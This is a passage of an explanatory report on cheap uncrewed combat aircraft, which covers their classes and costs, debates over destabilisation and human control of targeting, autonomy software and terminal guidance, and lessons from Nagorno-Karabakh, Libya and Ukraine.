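# Cheap uncrewed combat aircraft: why they are seen as destabilising, and the debate over human control

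## What these aircraft are and what "destabilising" means

Uncrewed combat aircraft are armed aircraft with nobody on board. A crew on the ground may fly one by radio, or software may fly it along a route that people set before launch. People call them all drones, from a small quadcopter carrying a grenade to a jet that flies beside a crewed fighter. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones over Afghanistan in 2001, and for some years few other governments had anything similar.

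Falling prices changed that. Ukraine built between 3,000 and 5,000 small attack drones in 2022, the year Russia invaded, and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. As these aircraft have spread, critics have argued that they make governments more willing to use force, help clashes escalate, reward whoever strikes first and drive an arms race. Supporters answer that they spare pilots' lives, deter attack and keep incidents small. The two sides often have different aircraft in mind and do not always mean the same thing by "destabilising".

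### Four classes of aircraft

One way to sort drones is by the older weapon each replaces. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* compares some to artillery or cruise missiles and others to surveillance aircraft or bombers.

The artillery substitutes are small quadcopters and first-person-view (FPV) drones. An FPV operator wears a headset that shows live video from the drone's camera and steers the aircraft into its target, where it explodes. Ordinary quadcopters can instead drop a small bomb and return. Just Security reports that FPVs cost $300 to $400 and have eased Ukraine's shortage of artillery ammunition. Battery capacity limits their range. A basic model can fly about 19 km and some more expensive ones 70 km, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) describes a $500 model, the Vyriy 15, doing work that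 used to take a $5,000 fixed-wing drone. Range also depends on the control link, and razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool* gives figures from 1 to 50 km for different types of communication. The manufacturer Tenet Industries, in *FPV strike drone*, lists a 2 kg payload for an ordinary model. TechRadar's *Cheaper than an iPhone* gives 8 kg for the Vyriy 15, though that drone needed a lighter warhead to fly 110 km.

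Like cruise missiles, one-way attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more and destroy themselves on the target. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, a 200 kg delta-winged aircraft with a 50-horsepower piston engine and a propeller. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives it a speed of about 180 km/h, a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km and a payload of 20 to 50 kg. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) lists a heavier warhead of 40 to 90 kg. Russia has produced new warheads for its own version, which may partly explain the difference. Ukraine's equivalent, the FP-1, carried 60 kg over 1,600 km in December 2025. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) lists a claimed price of $55,000 to $75,000 and a range of up to 3,400 km after an upgrade in July 2026.

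A price of "tens of thousands of dollars" for the Shahed is roughly as precise as the evidence allows, though nearly every article repeats a figure of $20,000 to $50,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* traces the estimates to a few observers early in the Ukraine war. An Israeli missile expert guessed as little as $20,000 to $30,000, while a British analyst who inspected the parts of a captured drone put it closer to $80,000. Phenomenal World (2026) calls such estimates unscientific and questions the neat comparisons with interceptor missiles that reporters base on them.

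Reusable armed drones fly slowly for a day or so, watch the ground, fire guided missiles and land again. The Predator was the original, and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, is still in American service. The Bayraktar TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar, is the type that smaller states buy. Shephard Media's *Bayraktar TB2* lists 31 customers, from Turkey and Ukraine to Togo and the Maldives. The defence publisher Janes gives the TB2 a range of 150 km and an endurance of 24 hours at a cruising speed of 70 knots. At that speed it would cover some 3,100 km in 24 hours, so the 150 km must be the reach of its link to the ground station. A newer variant uses a satellite link instead. One source gives the TB2's payload as 55 kg and another as 150 kg.

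TB2 prices depend on what the contract includes. Albania signed for three aircraft at $9 million. Kuwait paid $90 million for 18, or $5 million each, as part of a package of about $370 million that also included missiles, ground stations and training. Shephard Media calculates a price of nearly $9 million per aircraft from the Polish contract.

The Reaper costs several times more. The Air Force puts the price at $30 million to $50 million depending on sensors and weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026), while Air Force accident reports found by the military news site Task & Purpose put lost Reapers at $13 million to $26 million each, many at around $16 million. Reapers are reusable, but the same Inquirer story reports that the United States had about 185 when its war with Iran began in February 2026 and had lost at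 least 45 of them by August. Iran and its allies shot down many of these slow and often low-flying aircraft, and others crashed after their radio links failed.

The newest class is the uncrewed jet fighter, which the US Air Force calls a collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. It flies alongside crewed fighters and takes direction from their pilots. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the possible missions as air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. In June 2026 the Air Force chose two designs for production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. It has not disclosed the price, but Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, inferred a figure under $30 million. The programme's head had said it was meeting its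 target of about one-third the cost of an F-35, which was $82.5 million at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Each F-35 Variant Really Costs Right Now* reported that the F-35A has since risen to $92 million for the latest batches, and a third of that is nearer $31 million. The Air Force wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

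In the table, "combat radius" means the farthest an aircraft can fly out to fight and still return, so it is less than half the total distance flown.

| Class and example | Range | Payload | Reusable? | Unit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopters and FPVs | About 20 km for a basic FPV; record 110 km | About 2 kg; up to 8 kg on large models | FPVs no; bomb-dropping quadcopters yes | $300–500 for an FPV |
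| One-way attack drone: Shahed-136 | 1,000–2,500 km | 20–50 kg; up to 90 kg in some estimates | No | $20,000–50,000; estimates reach $80,000 |
| Reusable armed drone: Bayraktar TB2 | 150 km by radio link | 55–150 kg | Yes | About $3–9 million |
| Reusable armed drone: MQ-9 Reaper | About 1,850 km | About 1,700 kg | Yes | $13–50 million |
| Uncrewed jet fighter: CCA | Combat radius about 1,300 km | Two missile mounts under the wings; weight undisclosed | Yes | Around $30 million, inferred |
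| Crewed fighter: F-35A | Combat radius about 1,100 km | About 8,200 kg | Yes | $92 million |

For the price of one F-35A, a government could buy about 1,800 Shaheds at the upper end of the usual price estimate, or 230,000 FPVs at $400 each, but only three CCAs. Arguments based on low price therefore apply fully to Shaheds and FPVs, but much more weakly to uncrewed jets such as CCAs.

### Four senses of "destabilising"

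Critics who call drones destabilising most often mean that they lower the threshold for using force, which is how much must be at stake before a government orders military action. If an operation risks no pilots and little money, governments might start using force more often, ordering air strikes in disputes where they would once have sent a protest note.

Escalation happens after a clash has begun, when it grows more intense or spreads to new places and parties. The worry with these aircraft is that one side shoots down a drone, or a drone hits the wrong thing, and each reply is larger than the last.

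The third sense concerns what strategists call crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A weapon undermines it when it can do great damage in a surprise attack, and more so when the enemy could destroy it before its owner launched it. Both governments may then prefer peace but still fear that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

In an arms race, each side buys weapons over a period of years because the other side is buying them, and neither ends up safer. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* follows the Shahed design from Iran to Russia, the United States and China. Such fast copying is not enough to prove an arms race, since armies also copy a weapon simply because it works.

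These effects can work against each other. A government with drones might strike more often, yet find it easier not to escalate when it loses one. The US Air Force claims that pairing CCAs with crewed fighters will be "a powerful deterrent" because rivals will see no point in challenging American airpower. This would make a first strike less attractive, provided rivals do not respond by building more drones of their own.

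### No crew, low price, autonomy

Few drones are uncrewed, cheap and autonomous all at once, though people often use the word as if it implied all three. A Reaper has no crew on board, but it costs tens of millions of dollars, and people on the ground fly it and fire its missiles. An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone is cheap, but a person steers it into the target.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The basic Shahed flies for hours with nobody at the controls, but it does not meet this definition because people choose its target coordinates before launch. Iran developed the Shahed line from Israel's Harpy, adding satellite navigation. The Harpy does meet the definition, since it circles over an area and dives on the radars it detects there. Autonomous weapons need not be uncrewed aircraft. For decades, crewed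 warships have carried automatic guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without an order for each shot.

The fears divide along the same lines. The fear that leaders will use force more readily comes mainly from the lack of a crew. If leaders hesitate partly because pilots may die or be captured, removing the pilot removes that reason to hesitate, whether the aircraft costs $400 or $40 million. The question of what happens after a shootdown also relates to the lack of a crew, since no one aboard can be killed or need rescue.

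Because these aircraft are cheap, a poor state or a rebel group can afford a basic air force, and an attacker can send more drones than the defender has missiles to stop them. These large numbers increase the reward for striking first and are part of the reason people worry about an arms race. Autonomy raises different problems. Software can misidentify a target, two opposing systems can react to each other faster than anyone can follow, and it may be unclear afterwards who is responsible for the result. Autonomy also feeds the arms race, because no government wants slower machines than its rivals.

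These properties reinforce each other. Nobody can steer thousands of aircraft by hand, and jamming cuts the radio links that hand steering needs, so an army with many cheap drones has good reason to automate them. But the distinction between the properties matters in practice. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the remotely piloted Reaper, so it would not address the fear that leaders are readier to fight when their pilots are not at risk.

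### Where the human stands in an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into a series of steps called the targeting cycle: find a possible target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. A machine can do some of these steps while people do the others.

The US Air Force's first missile shot from a CCA, in July 2026, shows how an operator and an aircraft can divide the work. *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A, took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its software then received a target track, a continuously updated record of where the target is and where it is heading. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and it launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile by itself "within pilot-defined parameters", in the words of a general quoted in the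 U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. The missile was inert and the target was simulated, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), so the simulated track replaced the steps of finding, identifying and tracking a target.

The operator in that test was in the loop, meaning that a human must approve each attack. An AIM-120 homes on its target with its own radar in the last part of its flight, so the human who approves the attack does not steer the weapon all the way.

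With a small change, the same operator would have been on the loop, where a human watches and can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. For example, the operator could have authorised the software to fire at any track it classed as hostile, with ten seconds to cancel each shot. If jamming had then cut the link, or the software had fired at a dozen tracks within a second, nobody could have intervened in time, and the human would have been out of the loop. An aircraft that fires with its human on or out of the loop fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the difference between the two can be a few seconds.

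The US Air Force's policy is that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide to release one. The service buys the autonomy software separately from the airframe so that it can update the software quickly, and the Congressional Research Service expects that future CCAs may react to changes in battle faster than human operators can. If that policy changed, the same aircraft could begin releasing weapons autonomously without any change to its hardware.

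Whatever the human's role, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. It prohibits attacks when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

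## How much the aircraft do by themselves

In uncrewed combat jets, software already does nearly all the flying and has begun to take over some of the tactics, while people still approve the shots. The division is less clear for small drones in Ukraine, where radio jamming often cuts the operator off just before the drone reaches its target. Armies there have therefore let software control the last seconds of many attacks.

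### Flying, navigating and keeping formation

An uncrewed jet runs two kinds of software. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, calls them platform autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and under control, and mission autonomy, which makes tactical decisions. Bradley is a retired F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, a company that sells mission autonomy software.

Platform autonomy is an extended autopilot. Many times a second, it takes in the aircraft's speed, height, attitude and position and adjusts the control surfaces and throttle. To adjust them by the right amount, it also needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The same tail movement pitches an aircraft more sharply when its weight sits further back, so an autopilot with the wrong figures keeps making the wrong correction. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, the CCA prototype from General Atomics, crashed shortly after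 take-off. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a review traced the loss to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, and the type was flying again by 21 May with new software.

Human operators do little of the flying. According to Military Times (2026), a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours in February 2026 on Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software while an operator on the ground sent it commands. The operator tells such an aircraft where to go instead of steering it with a stick.

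Navigation usually depends on satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. Motion sensors can be used instead, but their small errors add up, and after an hour the aircraft may be kilometres from its estimated position. Some drones therefore use a camera to match the ground below to a stored map. This works poorly over water, snow or fields that look alike. People choose the destination in every case, but a navigation error can make the aircraft attack the wrong place even when they chose correctly.

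To fly in formation, the software tracks the positions of the other aircraft, using the drone's own sensors or a data link, and makes small corrections to hold a set distance. Late data is the main danger. If a fighter turns towards the drone and closes at 50 metres per second while the link runs half a second behind, the drone overestimates the gap by 25 metres.

The US Air Force has tested its uncrewed combat jets in stages. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. The YFQ-44A flew with F-35s in July 2026, but *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) described true teaming as still to come. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the YFQ-42A had also flown with fighters. The fighter pilots did not control the drones on any of these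 joint flights, which showed that crewed and uncrewed jets could share airspace but showed little about how they would fight together.

### Choosing tactics

Mission autonomy software uses information on where friendly and hostile aircraft are, how much fuel and how many missiles remain, what task a human has set and what limits apply. From this it decides where to fly, when to turn away and which aircraft should do which job. Developers write some of the software as fixed rules and train some of it in simulators, where it flies the same fight many thousands of times and keeps what works.

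The US Navy has tested mission software on BQM-177As, small jets that normally serve as targets. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, describes how a virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as leader and told the jets which patrol areas to defend. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those areas, the jets responded without further steering, and their software worked out the interception.

In a February 2026 flight for the Air Force, a YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from one company's mission software to another's and completed combat-style test points with both, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026). Anduril, Shield AI and Collins are competing to be the main supplier of this software, and the Air Force is expected to choose one in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile*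 (2026). Bradley says a software upgrade takes weeks, while new hardware takes years. Two aircraft that look identical could therefore differ a good deal in what they do without a human, and the same aircraft could differ from one month to the next.

In the most advanced tactical test so far, in autumn 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range counter-air tactics, both for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). In that kind of fight, aircraft approach to within missile range, fire, turn away so that the enemy's missiles run out of energy, and then decide whether to go back in. Within a group, one aircraft can use its radar while another shoots.

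Flying such a tactic on a test range is weaker evidence that it works than using it to beat an opponent who is trying to counter it. Simulator results have been misleading before. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a simulated dogfight contest in which software beat an experienced F-16 pilot all five times, but the software received its opponent's exact position, which no real radar supplies. Tactics that software learns in simulation can fail where the simulator was wrong, and the aircraft may seem to be flying confidently until the error becomes critical. Bradley, who has a product to sell, concedes that making mission autonomy work in real combat conditions is "genuinely hard".

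### How a fighter pilot directs a CCA

A fighter pilot is too busy to fly a second aircraft by hand, so the pilot gives orders and the drone's software works out the details. So far, pilots have given these orders through a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used one to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The tablet works with a computer module added to the F-22, which lets engineers load new software without rebuilding the fighter's own systems. The makers, quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, said the tablet and module gave the pilot end-to-end communication with the drone.

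An F-22 pilot first controlled an actual CCA in early October 2026. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In an operation, the exchange might run like this:

1. The pilot taps a patrol area on the tablet, and the order goes to the CCA by data link.
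2. The CCA's software plans a route, flies it and sends back what its sensors detect.
3. The pilot picks one of the reported aircraft and orders an attack.
4. The software flies to a firing position and launches the missile.

The pilot exercises judgement at steps one and three. At step three, the pilot relies largely on what the drone has reported, because the target may be far beyond the range of the fighter's own sensors. One pilot may have to do this for several drones at once. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter, and an Air Force general has warned that operators "risk drowning" in the data, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

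Until December 2026 the Air Force had tested these pieces one at a time. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s then flew roughly 2,900 km from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, which Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls their largest evaluation to date. It is the first exercise in which CCAs join a large mixed force. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, said it would be the first live run of the whole chain and would be small (Trevithick and Altman, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, 2026). He said the things to learn included whether the radio works and whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly. No results are public yet, and the Air Force has promised only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General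 Atomics* (2026).

### Recognising targets and releasing weapons

Recognising targets in the air is different from recognising them on the ground, because the sky is fairly empty and a large jet is hard to confuse with a truck. Software combines radar echoes, infrared images, tracks from other aircraft and replies from the identification transponders that friendly aircraft carry, then labels each track as, for example, friendly, hostile or unknown. But a broken transponder can make a friendly aircraft look hostile, and an airliner can stray into a war zone.

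To identify something on the ground, the software draws a box around an object in the video and gives it a label and a score for how well it matches that label. Engineers train the software on thousands of labelled pictures, and it does worse on anything those pictures left out, such as a tank under branches, an unusual angle or a plywood decoy. A high score for "pickup truck" means only that the object looks like one, and the image may not show whether soldiers or a family are inside.

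Weapon release is mechanically simple by comparison. The software takes in an approved target and checks range, speed and missile status before launching. The American CCAs have made two publicised shots. A YFQ-44A made the first in July 2026, and a YFQ-42A made the second in November, firing an AIM-120 from its internal bay, according to DefenseScoop. Both aimed at digital targets, so neither shot tested whether the aircraft could find and recognise a real one. The U.S. Air Force says that the human who decides on each shot also "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which depends on the radio link holding.

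Turkey and Australia got further on this point, and earlier. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma, a jet drone made by Baykar, launched two air-to-air missiles, shooting down a flying target drone with one of them. Later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, hit a jet-powered target with an AIM-120, Trevithick reports. According to Boeing, the crew of an E-7A radar plane authorised the shot and an F/A-18F shared target data. The US Air Force hopes to do something similar with the F-22, though the Australian shot was a scripted test against a target that did not shoot back. The Ghost Bat has since flown with an American F-15EX in the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*). Baykar also announced in December 2025 that two Kizilelmas had flown in close formation under their own software, almost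 a year before the American formation flights.

China has shown more aircraft but explained less about them. Its military parade in September 2025 included several new uncrewed jets, and an air force video that November showed one type, the GJ-11, flying with crewed J-20 and J-16D fighters. Footage of aircraft flying together cannot show who or what was directing the drone, so it supports the same modest conclusion as the American flights with F-35s.

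European companies have concentrated on the tactical software and have bought some of the airframes from others. In mid-2025 the German company Helsing and Sweden's Saab had software called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter through beyond-visual-range engagements, including one against a real Gripen. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot on board, who still decided whether to fire. Airbus has made the first European flight of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet designed by the American company Kratos.

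### Jamming and terminal guidance

Ukraine's small drones reached autonomy by another route. An FPV operator steers by radio, and a jammer near the target has an advantage because a signal's strength in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer on the target vehicle is 100 metres from it. If both transmit at equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 ÷ 100)², or 10,000, times stronger than the operator's. Even with a hundredth of the operator's power, the jammer's signal would be 100 times stronger. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, where steering matters most. Hills and trees add to the problem by blocking the drone's video signal as it descends.

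Terminal guidance lets software finish an attack that a person began. An operator flies the drone as usual, finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, often by placing a box around it. The software stores that patch of the image and searches each new frame for the best match. If the match is left of the centre of the picture, the software steers left, and it repeats this correction many times a second until impact. The attack continues even if the operator loses the link after marking the target.

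With these drones, a human finds, identifies and chooses the target, and software tracks and strikes it. Most of them therefore do not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. If smoke or a tree hides the target vehicle, the software may pick up a similar one beside it. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside.

The reported gain in accuracy from AI guidance is large. In 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency Brave1, told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted a hit rate of about 80 percent with AI guidance. A 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar reported a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI estimated in early 2025 that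 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, which fits the lower figures for drones without AI guidance.

| Who reported it | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, Brave1 (2024) | 30–50%; about 10% for new pilots | About 80%, a prediction |
| Bondar, CSIS (2025) | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Watling and Reynolds, RUSI (2025) | 20–40% reach the target | No figure |

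None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. Makarchuk's agency promotes the technology, and units may send their guided drones on easier missions or give them to better pilots. A hit also does not always destroy the vehicle. Still, guidance could pay for itself with a much smaller gain. An army with a hit rate of p uses an average of 1/p drones per hit, so it needs almost seven at 15 percent and fewer than one and a half at 75 percent. On those numbers, a guided drone would be worth buying at up to five times the price of an ordinary one. Even if guidance only doubled the hit rate, a guided drone would be worth up to twice the price. Guidance also saves trained pilots, who are scarcer than drones.

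Operators have ways to counter jamming without handing control to software. They change frequencies, look for moments when a jammer is off, and use larger drones as "motherships" to carry FPVs forward. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes these tactics as a cat-and-mouse game. The strongest alternative is a drone that unspools a hair-thin glass fibre, which carries commands and video. Radio jamming does not affect it, and the operator keeps control until impact. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and each drone still needs its own pilot. An army short of pilots therefore has a reason to prefer software even where fibre works.

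Uncrewed jets face the same pressure over longer distances. Bradley promotes Hivemind as able to carry on when "the datalink goes dark", while the Air Force promises a human in command at all times. Both can be true if a CCA that loses its link may keep flying and manoeuvring but may not shoot. In a war with constant jamming, though, that rule would often leave an expensive aircraft unable to use its missiles, and commanders would have a strong motive to relax the rule.

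### Reports of attacks with no human choice of target

Unlike the radar-hunting Harpy, the drones in the contested reports use cameras to find vehicles or people.

The most famous reported case of autonomous attack comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on the country described fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons had hunted down and attacked convoys and soldiers, without specifying which. Its example of the autonomous weapons was the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that explodes on its target. It said these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

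The panel did not say that an autonomous robot had killed anyone, although many news stories reported the episode as the first such killing. The "or" in its account leaves open which weapon hit whom, and the panel named no victim of a Kargu-2 and offered no flight logs or video of an attack in autonomous mode. A drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a data link after a human has marked the target. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the Kargu-2 cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, although its own marketing had praised the drone's autonomy. The panel's account shows that Kargu-2s were in Libya and that the experts believed them capable of autonomous attack, but not that such an attack took place.

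In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone, which it said could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had attacked targets without human involvement on a small scale. The company would know whether this was true, but it also gains customers by saying so. *New Scientist* published no independent evidence of a particular strike. The claim makes it likely that autonomous attacks on vehicles took place, but it does not show how many there were or how often the software chose the wrong target.

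In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined the drone's parts, including a small computer powerful enough to analyse video on board. This is good evidence about the hardware, although Ukraine's government has reason to portray Russian weapons as lawless. Wreckage can show that a drone was able to choose its own target, but armies rarely release the flight logs or operator recordings that would show whether a human had already chosen it.

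In the same month, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country. According to the SBU, when some drones lost their signal, software completed the mission along a planned route to a designated target. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of aircraft weeks or months before, but software may have settled which part of which bomber a drone hit in the final seconds. Whether that counts as human control may depend on whether choosing the target means choosing the airfield or the individual bomber.

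## What recent wars show about drones and air combat

In the wars since 2020, drones have transformed bombardment, but control of the air still goes to the side with better crewed fighters and long-range missiles. NATO defines air superiority as the ability to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from the enemy, and air supremacy as the point at which the enemy can no longer interfere effectively at all. A weaker side may aim for air denial, keeping enemy aircraft away without being able to fly freely itself. Drones have changed air denial mainly at low altitude. A side that can neither control nor deny the air may still bombard its enemy from a distance.

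### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian forces that held Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, and won in 44 days. Much of the world followed the war through Azerbaijani drone videos of Armenian tanks, trucks and missile launchers blowing up.

The drones could fly freely because Azerbaijan had first broken the Armenian air defences. Its forces fitted old An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them towards the front as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they gave away their positions, which Azerbaijan then hit with missiles and one-way attack drones. Turkish equipment jammed many of the remaining radars. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) puts Armenian losses in the opening phase at around 60 air defence systems. According to an open-source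 count it cites, Armenia shot down 26 drones in the whole war, only two of them Bayraktar TB2s.

Armenia's equipment was also old. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* explains that the TB2s flew too high for most of Armenia's Soviet-era missiles to reach, even when the crews could detect them. Russian-made jammers disrupted the drones for only four days, and the few modern missile batteries arrived late.

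Infantry decided the last big battle of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. Fog kept drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the town of Shusha and fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in its streets. Armenia accepted a truce within days of losing the town.

Newspapers and some defence analysts concluded that drones had made the tank obsolete. Kofman (2020), a specialist on the Russian military, argued in The Moscow Times that the war was more an evolution in airpower than a revolution, and that it showed again what aircraft can do to a large army with poor air defences.

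### The case against a drone revolution

Calcara and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in the journal *International Security*. They tested three common claims about a drone revolution: that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let weak states and armed groups match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

In reply, the article argues that since radar and guided missiles made the sky extremely dangerous in the 1960s, an aircraft has survived only if its own side could hide it from the enemy's sensors, or jam or destroy those sensors. It calls this a competition between hiders and finders, and holds that drones are subject to it like any other aircraft. To win, an army needs jammers, decoys, radar, data links and well-trained people. Few weak states have all of these, even if they buy many drones.

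The clearest test was in Libya, where the government in Tripoli lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020. Turkey sent it 12 TB2s in the summer of 2019, but the rival army of Khalifa Haftar had Russian short-range missiles and destroyed nearly all of them within months. In November Turkey added missile batteries and jammers that blinded Haftar's radars, which let the government resume its drone strikes. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their radars, aimed with cameras and began shooting down drones again, but Haftar had already lost the campaign.

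Around Idlib, Syria, in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones and then struck them with drones and artillery. When the Syrian army stopped using phones and sent messages on paper, the Turkish advantage largely disappeared.

Calcara and colleagues found no war in which drones had made the weaker side the stronger one. Azerbaijan, for instance, spent about $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, compared with Armenia's $638 million. The researchers concluded that an outside power can halt a drone-heavy offensive by giving the victim air defences, jammers and people who know how to use them. They also doubted that drones alone could make up for Ukraine's military inferiority to Russia.

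They studied only large reusable drones weighing more than 600 kg, such as the TB2 and the Reaper. One-way attack drones appear in the article mostly as supporting weapons, and FPVs were not yet common. They also conceded that their evidence was not definitive and that the technology was changing fast.

### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine at first followed the pattern that Calcara and colleagues describe. In the first weeks of the invasion, Ukrainian TB2s hit Russian columns, fuel trains and missile launchers while Russian air defence units were on the move and poorly coordinated. In the spring, Russia concentrated its army in the east and set up overlapping missile batteries and jammers, and TB2s could no longer survive near the front. Ukrainian pilots told *Foreign Policy* that summer that the aircraft had become almost useless. In July, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued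 in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* that enthusiasts for such drones had paid too little attention to their vulnerability. In 2025, after Ukraine had destroyed many Russian radars in Crimea, its navy published video of TB2s attacking again near the Black Sea coast.

Small drones became more important as the war in Ukraine went on. In 2022 artillery caused most of the casualties on both sides. By early 2025 Watling and Reynolds of RUSI estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. Zagorodnyuk was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20 and promotes its way of fighting. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because drone crews film their hits,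 which artillery crews seldom can, and often finish off vehicles that mines have already stopped. Even so, no other weapon in this war seems to do as much damage.

Russia uses small drones on the same scale. It reportedly sent 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukrainian forces in one 24-hour period at the start of December 2026, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). Crews on both sides quickly spot vehicles and groups of soldiers moving near the front and attack them within minutes. Russia has largely replaced large armoured assaults with groups of a few soldiers who advance from one hiding place to the next.

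The long-range raids grew later. Russia began launching Shaheds in September 2022. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS calculated that launches rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. The table continues the series by month. Its figures for Russian launches come from Ukrainian air force reports, as counted by the news agency AFP for 2025 and by Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) for 2026. The last column gives the Russian defence ministry's claims.

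| Month | Long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine | Ukrainian drones Russia says it shot down |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5,438 | – |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | – |
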